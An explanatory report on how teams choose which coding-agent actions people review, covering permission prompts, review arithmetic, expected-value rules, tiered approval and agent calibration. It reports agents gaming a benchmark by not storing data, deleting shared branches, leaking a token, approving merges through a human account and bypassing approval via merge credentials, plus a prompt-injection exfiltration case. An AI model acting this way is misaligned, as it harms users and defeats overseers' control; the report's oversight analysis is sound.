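# Choosing Which Decisions People Review in AI-Assisted Software Systems When Review Time Is Limited

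## Where people can be asked to judge, and why they cannot judge everything

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out software work by editing files, running commands and calling tools. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two common examples. Whoever gives an agent a task usually keeps some say over how it proceeds, because the agent stops at certain points and waits for a person's answer. These stops matter because an agent acts on real systems. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, whose mistakes mostly remain text. In live software, the same mistake can delete a file or leak a secret.

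Automated tests cannot take over all of this judging. They check software against written requirements, and Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that written requirements always leave out part of what people want. In one of their cases, an agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns a value when given its key. The agent made the store six times faster by no longer saving the values. Those in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, so the new code could work each one out when a test asked for it, and it passed all the correctness tests. Nobody had thought to write down that the store must keep what its clients put in. Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgment and realistic testing to become the two main bottlenecks in software development as code gets easier to write.

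### One task, from request to release

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move customers' addresses from an overcrowded database table into a separate one, and then delete the old column. Before the agent starts, the developer can set limits, such as commands it may never run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) calls this *a priori* control and lists it as one of four forms of oversight that developers practise, along with joint planning, real-time monitoring and review after the fact. These limits determine which steps will come to a person later, but don't yet judge any particular step.

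The agent can then present a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files, explores the code and writes a proposal, but it cannot edit the source until the developer approves. The developer can approve the plan and let the agent continue, approve it but check each edit, or send it back. In the address task, the developer can easily object at this point that the old column should stay for another month, because nothing has been built yet. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) compares the documentation of four coding tools and finds plan approval in two of them. In those two, the agent has to wait for approval only when the person has chosen to enter a mode that requires it.

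Partway through, the agent may find that the request left something open, such as whether to move the addresses of closed accounts too, and it can stop to ask the developer. Anthropic distinguishes such clarifying questions, which ask for missing information, from permission prompts, which ask a person to approve one proposed action before it runs. Both pause the work until a response arrives. Where several agents work together, a question may never reach a person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which questions go first to an orchestrator, the component that coordinates the agents, which decides whether a person needs to see them.

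AI coding tools stop for people most often with permission prompts, and what triggers a prompt depends on the settings. In Claude Code's Manual mode, most file edits, shell commands and network connections trigger one. According to OpenAI's documentation from March 2026, Codex in its "Auto" preset edits files and runs commands freely inside the working directory, but prompts the user before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. This kind of boundary is called a sandbox. In the address task, a trial run of the move against a test database on another machine would probably trigger a prompt.

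When the code is ready, the agent submits it as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can read before they are merged into the main code. Release is a separate step that can come days later. In the address task, release is the dangerous step because the old column is deleted from real customers' records only then. *Where Accountability Lives* finds that the four tools' documentation contains only two human approval requirements that do not depend on a setting. One bars the agent from approving or merging a pull request. The other applies to the hosted-deployment feature of the agent Devin, where the user must explicitly approve every release.

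The last chance for review comes after the work is done, when somebody checks that the addresses arrived intact. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practitioners and found that about half look at the result once the agent has finished. More than two thirds of those surveyed also interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when they think it necessary, which they can do only if they happen to be watching.

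### What makes a moment a decision point

A decision point is a moment when work can stop for a person's judgment and that judgment can still change what happens. An approval screen is not a decision point if the release goes out whatever the approver clicks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that an effective gate connects the reviewer's decision to a point of enforcement, so that a rejection changes which state the system can reach next.

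A system also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent stay paused. If the request is instead approved automatically after a minute, people who are away from their desks lose the chance to decide.

The judgment also has to come from a person, which cannot be assumed when agents work through human accounts. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of a financial-technology startup that required a second reviewer for every merge into its main code. For 71 of the 263 merges under that rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Those merges were recorded as reviewed, even though a person may not have looked at them.

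A notification gives people information without requiring a response. In Claude Code's "auto mode", an automated reviewer (a model separate from the working agent) judges proposed actions in place of the developer. When it blocks an action, the developer sees a notification and the action appears in a list of recent denials. The developer can open the list and retry the action by hand, but by then the agent has started looking for another approach.

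A log entry that someone reads after the effect has become permanent is not a decision point either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that rollback, the usual remedy for bad software changes, may be impossible for an irreversible action. Review after the fact is still a decision point if the reviewer can undo the effect. For example, one of Claude Code's modes accepts file edits automatically, and the developer looks through the changed lines afterwards and can still discard them. Similarly, a log entry recording that the address column was deleted marks a decision point only while a backup exists.

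### Terms for counting reviews

The examples in the table all use the same invented day. Coding agents take 10,000 actions that day, of which 700 trigger a permission prompt and 10 would do damage.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Sending a decision to a person instead of letting the system proceed | The agent tries to empty a storage folder, and the software passes the decision to the developer |
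| Review capacity | The number of reviews, or minutes of review, that people can give in a period at an acceptable standard | A team lead can read 12 pull requests a day with care, though she could click "approve" on 60 |
| Review coverage | The share of decisions that a person examines | The developer examines 700 of 10,000 actions: 7% |
| Base rate | The share of all items that are in fact wrong or harmful | 10 of 10,000 actions would do damage: 0.1% |
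| Detection rate | The share of wrong or harmful items put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops | Eight of the 700 prompts are for harmful commands, and the developer refuses four: 50% |
| Miss | A harmful item that gets through, past a person or an automated check | The developer approves a script that overwrites live customer data |
| False alarm | A harmless item that the system stops or sends to a person | A prompt interrupts the developer over a routine download |

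Six harmful actions get through on this day. The developer approved four of them, and the other two never triggered a prompt. The detection rate leaves out those two, so a team that tracks only that rate will not know about them.

Because 692 of the 700 prompts are false alarms, a flawless reviewer would approve almost 99% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but grants that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are careless or few commands are harmful. The same source offers a little more evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do push back when what they are reviewing invites an opinion.

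Authors use terms differently, and "coverage" is the one most likely to mislead readers. In papers on selective classification, where models can decline to decide a case, coverage is the share of cases the model decides alone. A review coverage of 7% would be a coverage of 93% in those papers.

"Escalation" also has a second meaning. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who work on Codex at OpenAI, use it for the agent's request to act outside its sandbox, which another model usually answers. This report uses it as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does, to mean handing a matter to a person. Anthropic's system stops the agent and does this after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The same article calls the share of dangerous actions that get through the "false-negative rate", which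 is one minus the detection rate. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses "catch" for the share of attacks refused and "false deny" for the share of harmless look-alikes refused.

### The arithmetic of the shortage

The 700 prompts are close to a published figure. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. They label the snapshot illustrative and warn that the proportions vary with the task and the configuration. Rounded to 7%, and with 30 seconds for each answer, a day of 10,000 actions costs:

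10,000 × 0.07 = 700 prompts

700 × 30 seconds = 21,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 hours

Over an eight-hour working day, a new prompt would arrive about every 41 seconds and take 30 seconds to answer, so answering prompts would fill most of one person's day.

The 30 seconds is an assumption, and the total is proportional to it. At five seconds a prompt, the total falls to just under an hour, but five seconds is hardly enough time to recognise a command and think about what it will do. At two minutes, which an unfamiliar script might need, the total is more than 23 hours. The 7% also depends on a sandbox that removes most of the prompts. If every one of the 10,000 actions needed a 30-second answer, reviewing them would take 83 hours and occupy more than ten people full time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports a similar claim from Anthropic, that its own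 sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

Receiving 700 prompts a day is heavy for one developer, but ordinary for a small team whose prompts all go to the same person. Anthropic writes of "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions per developer per day, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) mentions hundreds of prompts in a single session.

The sum leaves out the plans, the agent's questions, the releases and the finished code changes, which are growing in number. It also counts only time, but review capacity depends on how carefully people review as well. *Who Approved This?* (2026) warns that approval counts and elapsed times do not show what a reviewer read. It advises that, before drawing conclusions about capacity, teams separate time spent reviewing from time spent waiting and ask reviewers what they examine and what they leave to automated checks.

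### Two ways to fail

If a team reviews too little, harmful actions can run before anyone has a chance to object. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes one agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third that tried to alter the structure of a production database.

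A team can also ask for approval so often that people give it by reflex. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma in which many prompts lead people to click automatically and few prompts allow irreversible damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of respondents admitted to approving requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Both figures are self-reported and may well be too low. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Reviewers also become less likely to detect problems over a long session.

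In practice, the second failure tends to lead to the first, so a team that set out to have people check every risky command can end up with nobody checking any. Trębacz and colleagues report that some frustrated Codex users switch to a mode with no restrictions, while others write standing permissions that are far too broad. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which is enough to run almost any program. Similarly, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips prompts.

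*Approve What, Exactly?* simulates several approval policies, assuming that each prompt in a session makes the next approval more likely. The simulation does not show which policy is best, because their ranking changes with the assumed rate of fatigue. The paper concludes that sending fewer prompts helps only if the ones that remain are the ones that matter. In the invented day, for example, suppose the developer can properly consider 100 of the 700 prompts, and the software picks those 100 at random. On average, about one of the eight harmful commands will be among them, and the other seven will run unseen.

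## What makes a decision worth a person's review

A developer who can properly consider only 100 of 700 prompts needs a way to choose which ones to review. Comparing the loss each review can be expected to prevent with the time the review takes works better than ranking prompts by how dangerous they look, because a reviewer who cannot recognise a dangerous action will approve it however high it ranks.

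### The value of a review

Suppose an agent proposes an action that will run unless a person stops it. Six quantities determine whether asking the person is worthwhile:

- *p* is the probability that the action is wrong or harmful. The base rate is the average of *p* over all actions.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong action runs.
- *q* is the detection rate, the probability that the reviewer stops the action if it is wrong.
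- *c* is the cost of the review, in the reviewer's time and in delay to the work.
- *r* is the probability that the reviewer mistakenly rejects an action that is fine.
- *k* is the cost of a mistaken rejection.

If nobody reviews the action, the expected loss is p·L. If somebody does, a wrong action still gets through with probability 1 − q, the reviewer refuses a harmless one with probability r, and the team pays c in every case. The expected cost is then:

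p·(1 − q)·L + (1 − p)·r·k + c

Subtracting this from p·L gives the value of the review:

value = p·q·L − (1 − p)·r·k − c

So a review is worthwhile when p·q·L exceeds c + (1 − p)·r·k.

Suppose an action has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong (p = 0.001) and would lose $10,000 if it were. A review costs $2, which is one minute of a developer's time at $120 an hour, and r is zero. A reviewer who stops 80% of wrong actions prevents 0.001 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $8 of expected loss, four times the cost of the review. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewing the same action prevents $1.36 of expected loss, 64 cents less than the review costs. The review breaks even at a detection rate of 20%.

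Higher stakes can make up for a weak reviewer. At q = 0.136, the review is worth its cost once the loss exceeds about $14,700, but at q = 0 no loss is large enough to justify it.

Setting r to zero makes the review look slightly better than it is. If the developer wrongly refuses one harmless action in a hundred, and each refusal causes $50 of extra work, the review costs another 50 cents and the break-even detection rate rises to 25%. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) gives some evidence that mistaken rejections matter, though its reviewers are language models working on synthetic tasks. A reviewer with the authority to overrule an agent sometimes changed correct decisions to wrong ones. Giving the reviewer an explicit menu of actions stopped these mistaken changes for one of the two models tested, but that model then also failed to make useful corrections.

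### Being able to tell, and being able to stop it

Reviewing a high-risk decision is worthwhile only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong action and their refusal takes effect.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a request that a careful person would probably approve by mistake. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices against the accounts and send only the totals to the outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and later asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Each part of the request is valid, but sending the file completes something the user had ruled out. A reviewer who sees only the final request would almost never detect the problem, even if the loss would be large. The paper proposes showing the reviewer the consequence in a single statement, linked to the earlier events that support it.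 A complete log would contain the same information, but the reviewer would have to work out the consequence from it.

A reviewer's refusal has no effect if the agent can bypass it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) considers an agent whose code changes need a person's approval before they enter a protected branch, the version of the code that a team guards against unreviewed changes. If the agent holds the merge credential, it can call the merge function directly and skip the approval. The agent may then merge an error that the reviewer spotted, so *q* has to include only the errors that the review stops.

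Some published escalation rules leave out *q*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends escalating an action if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if it is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds a spending limit. This rule sends a person every irreversible action, whether or not they can assess it, so permanently deleting a scratch file interrupts them just as deleting a customer table does. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, comes closer to the formula. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends pausing agents only where a person's judgment changes the outcome, and giving the reviewer enough context to exercise that judgment.

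When the possible loss is large and the reviewer can't tell whether the decision is wrong, the team should usually change another part of the system, such as its backups, rather than the number of prompts. If a backup cuts the loss in the example from $10,000 to $200, the expected loss falls from $10 to 20 cents, so a $2 review would cost more than it could save.

### Where the rule comes from

An early version of the rule appears in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which covers when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to classify an input. As restated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), the machine should abstain when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds a fixed cost of rejecting, or p·L > c in the notation above. Chow's rule is therefore the special case in which the reviewer never errs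 (q = 1 and r = 0).

Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984) measures the value of information by how much better a person could decide with it. Howard objected to measuring information by probabilities alone, because news that you have lost all your money on the stock market would then carry as much information as equally likely news that you are having whale steak for supper.

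Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Its best bid has an expected profit of 27/96 of a unit. If a clairvoyant first revealed its costs, it could adjust the bid and expect 28/96. Perfect knowledge of the costs is worth only 1/96 because it changes the bid too little to add more. Howard treats this figure as an upper limit on what to pay for any real investigation of the costs, such as hiring accountants. In the $10,000 example, a clairvoyant reviewer would prevent the whole expected loss of $10, so no review is worth more than $10, whoever does it.

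*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats asking a person as one option among several. Horvitz's program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. If the user doesn't want the service, asking is usually less annoying than acting, but if the user does want it, asking is worse than acting. These differences produce two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

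A coding agent's software similarly chooses whether to run an action, ask a person about it or block it. Suppose blocking a harmless action costs $50 and the other figures from the example stay the same. With a detection rate of 80%, asking is the best option when *p* is between about 0.025% and 2.3%. The software should run the action below that range and block it above. With a detection rate of 13.6%, the range shrinks to between 0.15% and 0.55%, so a weak reviewer is worth consulting on far fewer actions.

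LookOut had an advantage over permission prompts because its questions were about what users themselves wanted, which they could hardly get wrong. A developer prompted to approve an unfamiliar script may have no idea whether it is safe.

### Irreversibility, reach, trust boundaries and authorisation

Four properties that people and software can observe, at least roughly, help to estimate *p*, *q* and *L* for a command.

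| Property | Meaning | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | How hard it is to restore the earlier state, and how soon it becomes impossible | Raises *L* |
| Reach | How much else the action affects, such as colleagues' work, shared machines or customers | Raises *L*, and lowers *q* if the prompt does not show the effects |
| Crossing a trust boundary | Data leaves the systems that the team controls, or outside code and instructions enter them | Raises *L* when data leaves, and *p* when outside material enters |
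| Authorisation | Whether the user asked for this particular action | Raises *p* when it is missing |

A decision can have one of these properties without the others. Deleting a temporary file is irreversible but affects nothing else. An edit to a project file may be unauthorised, but version control can reverse it, so Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project without a check. Sending a report to a customer crosses a trust boundary, but the user may have requested it.

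According to Anthropic, auto mode by default treats only the repository in which the user is working as trusted, and users can add other systems in the settings. It also treats anything the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" does not give the agent permission to act.

Review is well suited to catching actions the user didn't authorise. Users generally know what they meant, so a clear question about their intent can catch a high proportion of these actions with little effort. Reviewers tend to be less reliable at judging how far an action's effects will reach. Agents sometimes mistake a shared resource for a test copy, and a reviewer who reads only the command can easily make the same mistake.

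### Hard cases

One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In git, a version-control system, a branch is a separate line of changes that can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic, which adapted the case from its incident log, points out that the user may have meant only the local copies. Suppose there is a one in five chance of that, and that losing the branches would cost $500. A reviewer with a detection rate of 80% would then prevent $80 of expected loss. That is ten times as much as in the $10,000 example, because a misunderstanding is much more likely here.

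A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", which clearly authorised cancelling something. The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. The user had never named that job, and it could have belonged to somebody else. How much a review helps depends on what the approval prompt shows. The user could learn very little from a bare job number, but the job's owner and start time would probably be enough to decide. The agent could also look up the owner before asking anyone, which lowers *p* with very little effort.

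The command "git push" copies saved changes to another repository. Auto mode's default rules allow a push to the branch on which the session is working, but Anthropic's tests include pushes to untrusted repositories as attempts to steal data. The same command can push to a public or a private repository, because visibility is usually a setting on the hosting service. If the changes accidentally contain a customer list, a push to a private repository exposes it to colleagues who may already have access. If the repository is public, strangers may copy the list within minutes, and deleting it from the repository does not delete their copies.

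How alarming a command looks is a poor guide to whether a person should review it. Deleting the folder "node_modules" takes a forceful command and can remove tens of thousands of files, but they are downloaded libraries that a program can usually fetch again. "git reset --hard" can look routine, but it returns files to an earlier saved state and permanently discards edits that nobody had saved in git. If earlier saved work was never pushed, there may be no copy of it on another machine. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) includes both commands in a set of 125 agent actions labelled by hand. Turan labels 12 of the 16 alarming-looking actions as harmless and the other four, including the hard reset of unpushed work, as needing approval.

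### Fixed lists and judgment in context

Many tools begin with a fixed list of which types of action run freely and which need approval. Such a list handles hard cases badly, because whether an action like "git push" or deleting a folder does damage depends on where it happens. Whether the user authorised an action is even harder to capture in a list, since it depends on what they said.

A list that matches the text of commands will also miss a command that an agent writes into a file and then runs, or one that a Python script assembles. Anthropic instructs auto mode's reviewer to judge what the assembled command would do, and concedes that any list of rules "will inevitably be incomplete". A list of single actions doesn't help when the harm comes from a sequence of permitted steps, as with the auditor's file. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a design in which the orchestrator can also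 request a review because of a pattern across several agents' work, such as unusual behaviour or rising costs.

Judging each action in context leads to different mistakes than applying fixed rules. When Anthropic tested auto mode's reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it let through about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request) but had not mentioned force-pushing, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. A fixed rule requiring approval for every force-push would have stopped that action, because it applies whatever the user seems to have agreed to.

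A fixed rule is also harder to manipulate than a language model's rating. AWS warns against relying on a model to rate an action's risk if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent, since an attacker could plant text that causes it to rate the action as safe. AWS recommends letting fixed rules decide, with a model's rating as an optional input that the rules check again.

Lists therefore work best for the safest and most dangerous actions. They can exempt actions that change nothing, such as reading a file or searching text, and require review for the few that the team never wants run without approval. Judgment in context is more useful for the rest, because the same command can be harmless in one situation and destructive in another. A sensible way to combine the two is to let contextual judgment add reviews that the list doesn't require, but never remove ones that it does.

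### Tiered approval rules

Teams usually use these considerations to sort decisions into a few tiers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes three, based on impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own. Medium-risk actions run too, but the software notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, the administrator settings of the coding tool Cursor have four responses: allow, warn, require an additional check, and deny.

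If a medium-risk action can't be undone, such as sending an email to a client, notifying a person afterward is too late. The system should either get approval first or act without interrupting anyone, depending on whether the risk justifies the review time.

Tiers based on impact and reversibility are mostly estimates of *L*. A team can account for *p* by moving an action up a tier when the user's request was vague or the agent guessed the target. AWS suggests combining the type of action with signals at the time of the request, such as timing, frequency and recent anomalies. The team can account for *q* by asking, for each action in the approval tier, what evidence would show a reviewer that it was wrong. If nobody can answer, reviewers need better evidence or the action needs a different safeguard.

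Standing permissions let a person approve a pattern once instead of approving every action that fits it, so the person makes the judgment when granting the permission. AWS advises tying each permission to a specific command, form of input or resource, and keeping it revocable. Higher-risk actions should be ineligible or require fresh confirmation at set intervals. Permission to run a single test command in one folder fits this advice, but permission to run every command of a given type ends human oversight of that whole type.

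### When nobody knows the probabilities

The formula is hard to apply because it needs numbers that most teams don't have. Few could say whether a particular command has a one in 100 or a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and teams may have no good way to estimate the loss from a leaked file.

Choosing which cases people review only takes a score that ranks them correctly, even if its values mean nothing in dollars. Franc and colleagues compare Chow's rule with two alternatives that don't require a cost for handing a case to a person. One fixes the acceptable level of risk and lets the machine decide as many cases as possible. The other fixes the share of cases the machine must decide and minimises the risk among them. The researchers prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank cases by expected loss and hand over those above a cut-off. Their proof doesn't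 account for reviewers who miss errors, so for human review the ranking should follow p·q·L instead.

Horvitz also allows designers and users to set thresholds directly, without calculating expected values, though any threshold they choose implies some view of how bad different mistakes would be. LookOut let users set their own thresholds.

A team can then test how much its guesses matter. The figures in this table are invented, and each review costs $2.

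| Action | p | L | q | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push to a public repository | 0.01 | $20,000 | 0.5 | $100 |
| Delete remote branches after a vague request | 0.2 | $500 | 0.8 | $80 |
| Hard reset with unpushed work | 0.1 | $400 | 0.8 | $32 |
| Cancel a job with a guessed target | 0.1 | $300 | 0.8 | $24 |
| Push to a private working branch | 0.01 | $30 | 0.5 | $0.15 |
| Delete node_modules | 0.01 | $2 | 0.8 | $0.02 |

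If the estimate of p·L for any of these actions is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, reviewing each of the first four still prevents more than $2 in expected losses, and reviewing either of the last two still prevents less. The order of the first four can change, but the team can assign all six actions to tiers without better estimates. The result is more sensitive to the reviewer's detection rate. If losses were a tenth as large and the detection rate were only 13.6%, the public push would be the only action still worth reviewing.

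Turan's results depend heavily on the penalty assigned to missing a dangerous action. Turan sets a penalty of 1 for bothering a person about a safe action and 50 for letting through one that the software should have blocked. Escalation is then justified if an action has even a 2% chance of being one that should be blocked. On Turan's deliberately difficult set of actions, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty. Turan acknowledges that the 50 is a chosen value and that a less extreme one would change the result. With a penalty of 10, for example, the threshold would be 10%. Turan also assumes that a person stops every dangerous action they receive, but relaxes this assumption in a separate simulation. If the person caught only 13.6% of those actions, the original 2% threshold would rise to about 15%.

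People may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Because the reviewers were simulated, these figures are weak evidence of how much real developers would disagree, but it would still help a team to have several people assign the tiers and discuss the actions they disagree on.

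Errors in *p* can distort the ranking and also make a single cut-off for review less effective. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single cut-off no longer gives the best trade-off if the probabilities contain errors, and reports better results from separate cut-offs for separate classes of input. Its experiments classified remote-sensing images, so they are only suggestive for coding agents. But an agent may be overconfident about database changes and reliable about text edits, and a single cut-off would then send people too few database changes.

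### Decisions reserved for people

Another objection is that some decisions should go to a person even when the review is expected to cost more than it saves. The simplest reason is that a law or contract may require a person's approval.

Accountability can also be a reason to have a person review a decision. After a bad release, customers and managers may want to know who decided to go ahead and why. Both AWS documents recommend recording who made each decision, when, and why. But recording the reviewer's name does little for accountability if the reviewer had no way to understand the change.

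The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. In "On Making Life and Death Decisions" (1980), Howard argues that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without that person's consent. People may weigh dangers to their own lives against money, or appoint someone to do it for them, but nobody else may do it. Howard was writing about risks of death, so his argument applies most clearly to software that runs medical devices or vehicles. Saving a few minutes can be a reasonable basis for skipping a review when a mistake would waste only the developer's own afternoon, but it is a much weaker reason for exposing a patient to danger.

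The formula is also less suitable for catastrophic losses, because it treats a one in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $10. Weighing losses this way is reasonable when a company can absorb many of them, but not when a single loss could ruin it. In the same 1980 paper, Howard represents attitudes to risk with the function u(w) = −e^(−w/R), where *w* is worth and *R* is the person's risk tolerance, a sum of money that is larger for people who can bear bigger gambles. Under this function, a small chance of losing *L* should count like the same chance of losing R·(e^(L/R) − 1). For a company with a risk tolerance of $1 million, a loss of $10,000 counts as $10,050, but a loss of $3 million counts as about $19 million. Estimates of *p* are also least reliable for catastrophes, because a team has few or no past cases to base them on.

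Reserved decisions are best written as fixed rules, so that a person reviews them even when an agent is confident or an estimate is favourable. In *Guarded Commits*, the workflow always stops for a human decision when an agent tries to merge into a protected branch. Anthropic likewise says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The detection rate matters even more for these decisions, because the team cannot drop the review when the rate is low. If a reviewer would catch only 13.6% of bad database changes, the team has to give that reviewer more time, a trial run on a copy of the data, or help from a colleague who knows the database better.

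## Uncertainty, and when the agent should stop and ask

A fixed rule can stop an agent before it deletes a database, but it can't detect that the developer's request had two possible meanings. Often only the agent can notice this while the work is under way, so some stops depend on the agent recognising that it is unsure. Whether it should then ask a person depends on what it is unsure about.

### What the agent is unsure about

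An agent can be unsure what the user wants, unsure about a fact it could check, or unsure whether its work is correct. The address task includes an example of each.

The developer asked the agent to move customers' addresses but didn't mention closed accounts. If the agent can't tell from the project's files whether to include those accounts, it should ask, because the answer depends on what the developer wants.

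The agent may also not know whether the address field in the new table is long enough for every existing address. It should run a query to find the longest one. The developer would probably have to run the same query or guess, so asking would be slower and less reliable.

Once the agent has written the script, it may be unsure whether the script handles a customer changing an address halfway through the move. The agent can simulate that case in a test. If a realistic test is impossible, a colleague who knows the database could review the script, provided the review is likely to prevent enough loss to justify the colleague's time.

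Uncertainty about what the user wants is the only kind that always calls for a person, and even then the agent should first look for the answer in the information it already has. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing questions, notes that agents sometimes ask about things the requirements already cover.

A single confidence figure can't show which kind of uncertainty is present. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a shopping agent with low confidence. The agent should proceed carefully if it is struggling to choose between many similar products, but it should ask if the user requested "a shirt" without giving a size or colour.

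### How a system estimates uncertainty

The easiest method is to have the model state its confidence along with each proposed action. Matsnev asks the model for two numbers between 0 and 1, one for its confidence in the action and one for how incomplete the request seems. When the second number reaches a threshold, the software replaces the action with a question to the user. Matsnev tested this on five models, using simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately vague. On the household tasks, a score that penalises both needless and missing questions was 73% higher than when the model gave a single confidence figure. The tasks did not involve code, and Matsnev acknowledges that models tend to overstate their confidence.

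Another method is to run the model several times and compare the results. If five attempts sort a customer list by name and five sort it by date, the request probably didn't specify the order. This multiplies the computation needed, and the attempts can agree on the same mistake or differ in unimportant ways. *CONTRA* reports that an earlier method, which based its questions on differences between sampled programs, produced many unnecessary questions, while models left to decide for themselves often missed necessary ones. Its own method generates programs under each possible answer to a question and checks whether they behave differently. This is close to Howard's test of information, because a question is worth nothing if no answer to it would change the program. *CONTRA* reports better results than the other methods it tested on four coding agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini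 3.1 Pro.

A system can also use a separate predictor. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) trains a small classifier to recognise coding requests that are too vague, and a second model to write clarifying questions. The classifier then checks whether the user's reply has made the request clear enough. A classifier like this needs labelled examples, and if it reads only the conversation, it will miss gaps that become visible in the code. For finished work, the predictor can be another agent that reads the proposed change and estimates how likely it is to work.

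### Calibration and confident errors

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the changes it rates at 90% confidence should work.

Suppose an agent finishes 100 code changes. It states 90% confidence for 80 of them, but only 48 of those work, which is 60%. It states 50% for the other 20, and eight of those work, which is 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives the expected calibration error:

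0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 percentage points

Now suppose the team reviews every change with a stated confidence below 70%. The reviewer receives 20 changes, of which 12 are faulty. The other 32 faulty changes are among the 80 that the agent rated at 90%, so nobody reads them. Even a perfect reviewer with more time and better tools would catch only 12 of the 44 faulty changes, because the agent's stated confidence determines which changes are reviewed.

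Real agents have shown larger gaps than this. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real coding problems that usually require edits to several files. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model read the finished change and estimated the chance that it worked. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Across all the models and methods tested, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, so those failures would have skipped review under the invented team's rule.

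Better calibration alone would not fix this, because a reviewer needs failures to score lower than successes. If GPT-5.2-Codex had given every task a 35% chance of success, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would have been useless for deciding which changes to review. When Kaddour and colleagues compared a random success with a random failure, the success had the higher estimate 58% of the time for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, where a coin toss would give 50%. Rescaling GPT's estimates cut the calibration error from 42 percentage points to one, but left the changes in the same order.

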